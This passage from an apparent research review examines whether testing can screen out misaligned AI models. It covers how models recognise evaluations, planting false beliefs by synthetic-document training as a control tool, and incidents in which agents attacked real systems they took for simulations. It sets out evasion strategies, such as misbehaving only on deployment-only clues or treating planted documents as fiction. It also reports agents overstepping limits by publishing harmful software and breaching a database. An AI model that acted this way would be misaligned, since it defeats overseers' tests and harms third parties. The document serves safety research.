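To bring this below 1%, the principal needs 182 tests if ε is 5% and 919 if ε is 1%. If tests reproduce a clue one-fifth as often, the principal needs about five times as many tests.

Weak tests can mislead the principal badly, however. Suppose the clue is simply "test" or "real", and is right with the same probability in tests and in deployment. The paper's formulas give these chances that a misaligned AI with R = 1 passes everything:

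| Number of tests | No clue | Clue right 90% of the time | Clue right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 66% | 96% |
| 9 | 0.08% | 39% | 91% |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 2.1% | 61% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 2.9% |

With the 90% clue, a misaligned AI that has passed four tests goes on to misbehave on 90% of real tasks. If half of all AIs are misaligned, a principal that deploys after four passes now does worse than one that never deploys. The theorem guarantees good screening after enough tests, but a developer that underestimates how well its AI reads clues may stop testing long before that point.

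### Clues that appear only in deployment

Recognizing tests is much less useful to a misaligned AI than recognizing real tasks. Suppose it identifies 90% of tests with certainty but never gets proof that a task is real. It behaves well in the tests it recognizes, but the other 10% look exactly like deployment. It therefore can't misbehave in deployment without risking the same behavior in a test, and it gets through fifty tests without being caught only about 3% of the time.

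Now suppose the AI never recognizes a test, but 60% of real tasks contain a clue that no test contains. If the AI misbehaves whenever it sees the clue and behaves well otherwise, it passes every test, however many the principal runs, and gets an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from deployment.

If the clue appears on only 40% of real tasks, this plan has an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. To make deployment worthwhile, the AI has to misbehave on some tasks without the clue, which exposes it in testing. It passes nine tests 7.5% of the time, and its chances keep falling as the principal adds more. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for screening to work, but not necessary. Chen and colleagues show that for a clue of this kind, perfect screening fails once the clue's probability in deployment reaches 1/(R + 1). This threshold falls from 50% at R = 1 to 20% at R = 4, so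 an AI with more to gain from misbehaving can rely on a rarer clue.

In the model, the AI also gets only one real task, while a deployed system may do thousands. If each real task had a 5% chance of containing the clue, the AI would be more likely than not to have seen it by the fourteenth. If the AI doesn't much mind doing ordinary work properly in the meantime, and cares mainly about one large opportunity, waiting could be worthwhile even when far fewer than 50% of real tasks contain the clue.

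### What could a test not reproduce?

Chen and colleagues don't list the facts that could serve as deployment-only clues, so any list has to be inferred from their condition. Many flaws that make a test look fake don't leave the AI with such a clue, because the developer can fix them. It can copy real file names, customers' writing styles and half-finished code from its logs, and it can put any date on a test. News of a recent event would prove that a task is real only if the AI knew that no test came after the event, and it can't know that if the principal keeps testing during deployment.

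The consequences of an action are harder to reproduce in a test. When an AI places a real order, the goods arrive, the supplier's accounts match the bank's, and people who know nothing of any test act on the order for months. A test designer can fake any one of these. But the AI decides where to look after the designer has finished, so the designer has to prepare for every place it might look. A test therefore has to simulate more of the world as the AI gets better at gathering independent evidence.

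The principal could save this effort by letting tests have real consequences, but then the AI could do real harm during a test. The model applies only to tasks that the principal can simulate convincingly, that matter only in deployment, and that the principal can judge accurately in testing. Some tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof, are much easier to judge than others, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable tasks, such as carrying out long plans, may be the hardest to simulate and judge.

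A principal doesn't have to reproduce an expensive clue in every test. If it stages the clue in a random 1% of tests, the formula above gives 919 tests, of which only about nine would contain the clue. This works only if the AI knows that the principal sometimes stages the clue, or at least can't rule it out. The principal therefore has a reason to be open about how far it goes to make tests realistic. Secret staging may still catch a misaligned AI, but it can't discourage one that believes the clue can't be faked.

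AIs can also mistake real people or systems for part of a test. In a British government exercise in July 2026, an agent treated two real software developers as part of the test (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

### Suspicion and the ability to tell

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before their release, describes this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

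That figure alone doesn't show that screening would fail. An AI in the four-test example should be even surer that it is being tested, and the principal still catches it 97% of the time. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and if it has the same thought on real tasks, it learns little from having it in a test.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured how often models suspected a test separately from how well they could tell a test from real use. They tested whether models working as AI research assistants would sabotage safety work, in scenarios that another model simulated. When it could reason first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test, unprompted, in 36.3% of cases, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. But when the researchers asked both models to tell the sabotage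 scenarios from real use, Opus was slightly better, by 2 to 3 percentage points in some settings.

They also checked how realistic a test can be. They had a model summarize tasks from records of AISI staff using a coding assistant, then reran those tasks in a close simulation of the assistant. When shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the sabotage scenarios, run in the same simulation, still looked more like tests than real use did.

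The task is probably the reason. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an artificial environment from suspicion caused by an unusual request. If an AI would find the same request just as suspicious in deployment, its suspicion doesn't help it tell a test from deployment, and the clue meets Chen and colleagues' condition. But if the principal tests only dramatic temptations and deploys the AI on routine coding, a routine task is a clue that the AI isn't being tested. The principal can fix this with little effort by including many routine tasks among the tests, provided that the AI could do something wrong in them that the principal would recognize.

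*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six OpenAI models in a test of whether an agent respects warnings and in similar real situations, taken from anonymized records of OpenAI's coding tool. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Suspicion was therefore evidence of a test, but every model failed to mention it in at least 16% of test cases. If a model's only clue were whether it became suspicious, both outcomes would be common enough in tests for screening to work. By the formula above, a misaligned AI with R = 1 would pass fifty such tests less than 2% of the time.

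That estimate is probably too hopeful, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six models, and the classifiers could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six.

Hsu and Arnesen also found that the models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A misaligned AI trying to get deployed would do the reverse. The models' behavior depended on what they thought the test was for. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose, rightly or wrongly, changed its behavior substantially. The test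 cases only approximately match the real ones, so the gap between behavior in the test and in real use may be partly due to a difference in difficulty.

Evidence about how awareness of a test changes behavior is scarce elsewhere too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

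*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of how well models tell tests from real use. Twelve models read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions about which kind each was. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family. Many of the tests were short quizzes not designed to look real. Small features of style also affected the scores, since all twelve models rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use.

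A score like this can't show whether screening would work, because it doesn't distinguish recognizing tests from recognizing real tasks. A model would score 0.89 if it identified 78% of tests with certainty and could only guess about everything else, or if it identified 78% of real tasks with certainty and guessed about the rest. With R = 1, a misaligned AI of the first kind would pass fifty tests about 0.1% of the time, while one of the second kind would always pass them. A developer most needs to know how often its model can be certain that a task is real, and none of these studies reports that.

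Whatever that number is now, it may rise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even replays of real conversations can be recognizable as tests if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. A developer can run more tests to compensate if the delegate gets better at guessing which tasks are tests, but if some clue appears only in real tasks, only more realistic tests will help.

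## Do beliefs trained into language models hold up under scrutiny?

A developer that can't make its tests look like real work could instead try to change what a model believes about its situation. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) suggested this as one way planted beliefs might reduce the risk from misaligned models. A model that is wrong about how its developer secures and monitors it would be easier to control. They think making the model less certain of its situation may be enough, even if it doesn't firmly believe anything false.

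They also proposed using planted beliefs in honeypots (the staged temptations described earlier), in place of what a model knows about dangerous subjects, and in research that trains models to be misaligned in order to study how misalignment arises.

### How developers plant a belief

Wang and colleagues start with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. One of their claims is that cakes should go into a 450°F oven and contain frozen butter (the usual advice is 350°F and butter at room temperature). A language model then turns the description into training documents:

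1. It lists the key facts that sum up the claim.
2. For each fact, it thinks of kinds of documents that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles.
3. It turns each kind into more specific ideas, and writes several documents for each idea.
4. It criticizes and rewrites each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the description.

The developer trains the target model to predict the text of these documents, as if they were part of its original training data. The developer never asks the model a question about cakes or rewards it for an answer during this training. For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents for each claim.

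They measured belief in four ways. Two were multiple-choice tests, one of general knowledge about the claim and one with the true and false versions as options. The third was an open question about the subject. In the fourth and strictest, they showed the model both descriptions of the world and asked it to reason about which was more likely true.

The models adopted all but the most implausible claims, and scores on the strictest measure fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but it recognized that the law was wrong when it saw the true and false descriptions side by side.

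Wang and colleagues also tested two of the proposed uses in simple settings. In one, models trained on false claims about hazardous subjects almost always repeated them, even when a user tried to get around the models' safety training. In the other, planted beliefs led models with harmful goals to take actions that a developer could detect.

### Three tests of depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked at how closely a planted belief resembles one that a model learned in its original training. They planted 24 false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods:

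- **Prompting.** They had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the one that worked best.
- **Local weight edits.** A technique called AlphaEdit changes the particular weights that link a subject to a fact, for example cake baking to 350°F.
- **Document training.** They used 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. The web pages help to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

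The first test checked whether the model used the claim in related reasoning. For example, a model that believes baking requires a hotter oven should write different code for a smart oven and give a different estimate of what bakeries spend on maintenance. Models taught claims through prompting or document training passed, except on the least plausible ones. Models with edited weights mostly failed, and the edits often changed one detail but not what follows from it.

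The second test was whether models kept a belief when challenged. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but models trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade Sonnet 4 that it was true.

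The third test used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the planted claims as true, whether the claims had been planted by prompting or by document training. In a harder test, the researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 claims they hadn't planted. They then trained probes on 59 of these 60 claims and tested them on the one left out. These probes detected most of the planted false claims.

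The results for document training depended heavily on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Used in related tasks? | Survives challenge? | Does the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | Usually | No |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Yes | Usually | In 2 of 5 cases |
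| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Gross error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Often not | Yes |

The first row overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose surprising real events whose false versions the untrained model already found plausible. The last column may also mislead, because a probe can pick up differences unrelated to disbelief. For instance, the synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

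### Argument and reflection

Argument alone did little to weaken the more plausible beliefs. When Slocum and colleagues pointed out that a planted claim contradicted something else the model knew, the model often kept both, for example by replying that the matter required a nuanced understanding. A model can keep both claims this way even if its reply is weak.

The researchers also planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They tried four methods of making it think for longer, but none consistently weakened the planted beliefs either. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and some of those changes were from the truth to the false claim.

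This is weaker evidence about future models than it may seem. Qwen mostly repeated itself beyond about 1,200 tokens (roughly 900 words), so the experiment didn't show what much better thinking would do. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that current training gives models little reason to question what they firmly believe. Developers could change that if they wanted models with better judgment.

A model might also find a planted belief by looking for beliefs that seem out of place. When the researchers asked models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the planted claim. They seem to have noticed that the subject stood out, rather than that the claim was false. They named it about as often when told that they had recently learned something true as when told that they had learned something false. Still, a model that suspected its developer of planting beliefs would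 know which ones to check first.

### Belief or pretense

A model can go along with a claim without believing it. This matters for belief-based control because a misaligned model that is only playing along may stop once it has something to gain.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* shows that belief measures can easily fail to distinguish belief from pretence. After training on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling, Llama 3.3 70B scored between 48% and 78% on the four measures that Wang and colleagues had used. When the untrained model was told to pretend that the claim was true, it scored 100% on all four, and stayed at or near 100% under two of Wang and colleagues' stress tests.

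Slocum and colleagues got a different result when they tried the same method. The model they told to pretend did well on simple questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. The wording of the instructions may explain the conflict, and that possibility is a reason not to rely on any one version of the test.

A better check might be to test models in situations where pretending to believe a falsehood would do real harm. The researcher who ran the honey experiment tried to train a model to believe that bleach works as a sports drink, then asked it questions as a user who was clearly about to drink some. Only a model that really believed the claim should have approved. The results didn't fit this prediction, but a reader pointed out that the model scored low even on ordinary questions about bleach, so the training may not have worked. Slocum and colleagues had more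 success with this kind of test. When acting on a falsehood would do real harm, their document-trained models stuck to subtle errors and false past events much more often than a model that was only pretending to believe them.

Even this check can fail, because some models do harmful things in fictional scenarios. The researcher who ran the honey experiment found that the reasoning model R1 complied with a harmful request even when the prompt said the scenario was fictional and R1's reasoning acknowledged this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that researchers have to check for a planted belief the same way they check for any other, so doubts about role-play and context apply equally to both.

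Sutradhar and Roger (2026) ran into the problem in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* while trying to avoid the new run that document training needs for every claim or set of claims. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false claims. Each document came after a tag that stated its claim, and they hoped the model would then believe whatever they put in the tag.

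An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag as its source. On simple questions about claims the model had not trained on, its answers met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. But these beliefs were less resistant to push-back than beliefs produced by a separate training run for each claim.

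They also rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate, but it may only have taught the model not to mention its source. To look for hidden disbelief, they used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed a false claim from the tag, and rare in the trained models.

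Sutradhar and Roger measured only changes in behavior for claims about the model's own situation, and they don't say that the model believed those claims. In early experiments, the tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt. A principal would need to instill this kind of belief to mislead a misaligned model about monitoring, but the evidence that this can be done is much weaker than for claims about cakes or concrete.

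### Effects on other beliefs

A developer also needs to know how planting a falsehood affects a model's other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* studied this in Llama 3 models of two sizes. The author planted three of the claims that Wang and colleagues had classed as egregiously false, then measured how strongly probes rated other statements as true.

Related beliefs changed in the smaller model. When the probe's rating of the cake-baking claim rose by 0.53, its average rating of statements that the claim made more likely rose by 0.27. In the larger model, the rating of the claim rose by 0.38, but the ratings of related statements fell by 0.02. The larger model's related beliefs clearly moved in the expected direction for only one claim, that the result of a mathematical expression depends on where you are.

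This may limit what a principal can achieve with a planted belief. A delegate that believes a library corrupts data, but not that the library's users have lost data, will act on the belief only where the subject comes up directly. However, Slocum and colleagues found much wider effects in a model almost nine times as large, and found that more varied documents increased them. The probes and the behavioral tests may also measure different things.

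The study also found that planting a falsehood made a model's true and false beliefs harder to tell apart. The table gives the probe's average ratings for the larger model.

| Training text | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False: cake baking | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False: a new dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False: mathematics varies by place | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
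| Neutral dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Truthful conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The paper concludes that false training data specifically damages a model's grasp of the truth. But training on correct mathematics narrowed the gap between the model's ratings of true and false statements about as much as training on falsehoods did, so part of the effect probably comes from training on any narrow, unfamiliar text. The gap narrowed in the larger model because it rated true statements lower, and in the smaller model mostly because it rated false statements higher.

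Sutradhar and Roger report that models trained to believe a single false claim lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, although their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics did not fall noticeably. The model trained on many tagged claims kept most of this ability. They tested this by asking models about 24 real examples and sets of fictional ones that included Hogwarts and an imaginary Ondari River.

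### Warnings that models ignore

A more capable model should be better at recognizing synthetic documents as fakes, but this may not stop it from believing them. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in grossly false claims. They also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a post about the technique for planting beliefs before using it on that model, and the technique worked just as well.

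In 2026, another group of researchers tried much heavier warnings and found an effect they call negation neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, and added long warnings before and after each document that the claim was false. They trained Qwen3.5-397B, a model with about 400 billion parameters, on the documents.

| How the model met the claim | Average belief rate |
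|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in its prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

The model mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt, so it could clearly understand the warnings. But when it was trained on the documents, it learned the claims almost as well as it would have without the warnings. Even warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not prevent this. In a smaller model, labeling a claim as fictional, or as only 3% likely to be true, also had little effect.

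Two changes did lower the belief rate. When the documents also gave the true version of events, it fell to about 40%. When the denial was part of the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", it fell to between 0% and 7% for the two claims tested.

The researchers think training strongly tends to produce a model that treats a claim as true. They trained a model to deny one claim in conversation while it also learned from the documents with warnings. The model learned to deny the claim and predicted the documents just as well. When they stopped the denial training and continued with the documents, the model quickly came to believe the claim again.

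Negation neglect helps in one respect with planting beliefs in stronger models. The method doesn't depend on fooling the model, so a model that gets better at spotting fakes may still absorb them. Slocum and colleagues tested models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that planting worked as well or better in the larger ones. They also found that GPT-4.1 was especially receptive.

Training beliefs into a model with planted documents seems to rely on a flaw that developers have good reason to fix. The same flaw can cause a model to learn misinformation from a text that debunks it. It also led one of the models tested to learn bad behavior from examples that came with explicit warnings against it. If developers get models to heed such warnings, planted documents that a model recognizes as fakes may stop working. Early attempts to train the flaw away had mixed results.

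A misaligned model that noticed planted documents during training might also be able to protect its beliefs by treating the documents as fiction. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the belief was gone. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role instead of changing its mind. Nobody has shown that a model can do this on purpose.

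Sutradhar and Roger think planting beliefs could get harder as models become more certain of what they know and better at examining themselves. All the models in these experiments are well behind the best current ones, so the successes so far are only a rough guide to how well planting would work on more capable models.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

The delegate in the theory multiplies its odds on a claim by the strength of each new piece of evidence, so it needs more evidence to accept a claim it finds implausible. Language models are similar in that implausible claims are harder to plant in them. For most of the claims they planted, Slocum and colleagues could predict how well the planting would work from the probability the model gave to the false answers before that training. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures.

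But models give far too much weight to repetition. Suppose a Bayesian reader thinks a claim has a one in a thousand chance of being true. The reader also thinks a large set of supporting documents would certainly exist if the claim were true, and that there is a 1% chance somebody would fabricate such a set if it were false. After reading the documents, the reader should give the claim a probability of about 9%, whether there are a hundred documents or forty thousand. Language models typically start to accept a planted claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and further documents strengthen the belief. The effect is the same whether the documents cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all.

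Models also respond differently to the same evidence depending on whether they are trained on it or read it in a prompt. If we treat the belief rates in the negation experiment as probabilities, training on the documents with warnings multiplied the odds of the false claims by about 300, while putting those documents in the prompt multiplied the odds by about 7. A prompt holds far fewer documents than a training set, but a Bayesian reasoner that understood the warnings shouldn't reach the 88.6% belief rate seen after training, however many documents it read.

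The probing study found another departure from Bayes's rule. Evidence that favors a claim by 3 to 1 should raise a belief of 0.50 to 0.75, but a belief of 0.05 only to 0.14. Instead, beliefs close to 0 or 1 changed more than those in the middle. A planted claim may be stronger evidence for some statements than for others, so this isn't a clean test. But the probe's ratings were not consistent probabilities even before any false training. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, yet the smaller model's average rating was 0.64 for statements that would follow from place-dependent mathematics and 0.59 for their negations.

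The Bayesian delegate also has a single probability for each claim and uses it in everything it does. A model that uses the inverse cube law in a physics problem but rejects it in a direct comparison has no single probability for that law. A principal that plants a belief in such a model has to consider when the model will use it, as well as how strong it is.

### When the model meets evidence

Wang and colleagues warned that an agent on a long task might come across information that points to the truth, reason about it, and stop believing the planted claim. Slocum and colleagues tested part of this by writing the start of the model's answer themselves, including a web search and results that described the truth in detail. Belief in the planted claims fell substantially, and by much more than when they argued with the model or told it to examine its beliefs.

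For most kinds of claim, the original model accepted falsehoods supported by search results about as often as the trained models accepted the truth when the results supported it. So the planted beliefs may have been as strong as ordinary ones, and models may trust whatever a search returns.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that developers who planted beliefs in deployed agents would need to keep the agents away from detailed evidence against those beliefs. Planting beliefs therefore relies on the same assumption as the persuasion model, that the principal is the delegate's only source of information, and this assumption is false for an agent with a web browser.

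In this experiment, though, the researchers, not the model, decided to search, chose what to look for and judged whether the source was reliable. Their practical tasks were no closer to a real investigation. In one, a model trained to believe that traders unconsciously favor prices based on the Fibonacci sequence had to improve a trading program. The task listed tools for analyzing past prices and testing strategies on them. The model cited the made-up research and planned to build the theory into the program. Its answer included a test of the finished program on past prices, but only as sample code, so the model got no results that could have contradicted the theory.

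None of these studies let a model with a planted belief run its own search, measurement or program and then see the results. That would be the most direct test of whether belief-based control can survive independent evidence, and researchers have barely begun to run it.

Such a test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could train the false belief from the earlier example, about a software library, into a model, then give the model a task for which that library is the best tool and let it run the library. They would record whether the model tests the library without being asked, whether running it without problems changes the model's stated belief, and whether the model then uses it for the task. For comparison, they would also need a model that only pretends to hold the belief and another whose library really is faulty.

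The existing evidence supports very different predictions. A Bayesian delegate that starts at odds of 99 to 1 would change its mind after five of the clean runs described earlier. A model that gives as much weight to test results as to search results might need only one. A model that treats test results like arguments might explain away every clean run as a special case. A model that never tests the library would keep its belief unchallenged.

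A model that discovers the truth during one task may not remember it in the next. What it reads or measures stays in its context and doesn't change its weights, so a fresh copy starts with the planted belief intact unless it can read what earlier copies found. The theory instead assumes that the delegate remembers every clean run.

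## How well do AI agents gather evidence, and do they act on it?

Researchers have not yet run the library experiment, but two kinds of evidence from 2026 give some idea of how it might turn out. The first is measurements of how efficiently AI systems run experiments, which show that the best system is now more efficient than human experts. The second is a series of accidents that show what AI agents do with evidence that contradicts what their principal told them. Another model from that year attacked real systems while insisting, against plain evidence, that they were simulated.

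### How efficiently can a model experiment?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The problems are secret, but in a similar example from the paper, the model must choose the best 500 million tokens of web text, out of about 5 billion, for training a small language model. The tested model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results, so the test measures judgment more than programming skill.

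Each attempt got 40 hours of computing on one high-end processor. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, also worked under these limits and with the same AI programmer. The best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

To measure efficiency, Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing the expert and a model need to reach the same score. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert had after 40, the model is twice as efficient. If the model finishes with a lower score than the expert, they look at how quickly the expert passed that score. OpenAI's older model o1 has an efficiency of 0.07, because the expert would have needed about three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

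Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This figure averages all of the model's attempts but uses only the best expert ones, so the model's lead over a typical expert is probably larger. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

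### What this implies for the price of evidence

In the earlier model of a delegate that gathers evidence, λ is the amount of resources the delegate uses per unit of uncertainty it removes. If most of those resources are computing, doubling the delegate's computing efficiency roughly halves λ.

Suppose a human expert in the running example has a λ of 1. The principal's best scan then makes the expert cautious on 41% of tasks. For a delegate 2.3 times as efficient, λ is about 0.43 and caution falls to 33%, close to the 30% under full disclosure. At the two ends of the confidence interval, caution is 39% and 30%. If λ started at 1 and kept halving every three months, the principal's influence would shrink from 34 percentage points to 10 after three months and to about 1 after six.

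The comparison is rough, partly because *TasteVal* measures how good a solution is, not how much uncertainty the model has removed. A model can improve its score by trying standard methods without learning why they work. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it found none with a component new to the literature.

The models' final scores have improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months. The models are getting faster at reaching results they could already reach, more than they are reaching new ones. A principal might therefore lose its influence quickly over easily tested questions and keep it longer over hard ones. In the λ model, by contrast, all evidence becomes easier to gather at the same rate.

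The problems also had a clear measure of success, which real investigations often lack. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the earlier Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. λ also includes things that research skill can't reduce, such as a penalty for opening a forbidden file.

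Models are still worse than the experts at judging whether a result is real or just noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and single runs can mislead. For example, a researcher who tries ten equally good methods once each and keeps the best will, on average, overestimate it by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise. A delegate that investigates this way could abandon a true belief as well as a false one.

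Choosing what to investigate seems harder for models than running the investigation. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. The test measures agreement with expert opinion, not whether the preferred research turned out well.

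### Agents that took the internet for a simulation

In these tests, the model knows that its job is to gather evidence. An agent with another job has to notice evidence it didn't ask for and decide whether to act on it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's models failed to do this.

The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic believed this, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the real internet. The instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack.

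The mistake created something close to the missing experiment, since a principal gave its delegates a false belief and they had hours to find evidence against it. But the belief came from a prompt rather than from training, and it was partly true, because the practice systems really were simulated.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It reached the internet early on and spent most of the session trying to publish a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems eventually installed. It also got into a real company's database. It saw a great many real websites and services, which it described as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment." When a website's defenses against bots made it suspect that the internet was real, it wrote that publishing the package would then be a real attack and not acceptable, but in the same passage it concluded that it was probably in a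 simulation. When real security companies scanned its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

Mythos 5 could read this evidence correctly. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each output from the session in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model had clearly judged only 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

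Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers were yes. By the time it published the package, almost none were, although it had seen far more of the real internet. Later, the software replaced the long transcript with a summary to save space, and the share of yes answers rose to about 40%. The model's record of what it had done and concluded seems to have sustained its belief that its actions would not affect real systems.

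After its practice target shut down, an unreleased research model wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning and ran tests to find out whether the internet was real. The results were mixed. For example, security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back faster than seemed possible over a real connection. The model wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It had judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while fresh copies of the model put the figure at 66%. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

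This model later recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack, but that may have been luck. In replays from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. Otherwise, it might have continued indefinitely.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that it was attacking a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's. An early version of Opus 4.6 also assumed that outside systems were part of the exercise, but only after it had broken its own target and the command for giving up had failed. It tried to give up seven more times.

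### When evidence changes what a model says but not what it does

In the theory of persuasion, evidence changes a delegate's belief, and the belief determines its action. Anthropic tested both steps by editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from the same point.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Share that carried on without it | Share that carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | About 45% | About 45% |
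| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | About 45% | 0% |
| Research model | A statement, in its own reasoning, that the situation was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the company forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

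In the first row, the added signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it was no less likely to go ahead. The plain statement stopped it from publishing the package as planned, but in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated place to publish it.

Opus 4.7's action depended on its belief about permission, and more evidence that the company was real made no difference. To steer a delegate through its beliefs, a principal therefore has to know which belief the delegate's action depends on.

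When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since then. A Bayesian delegate's belief wouldn't weaken this way, because the reminder would be just as informative three steps later.

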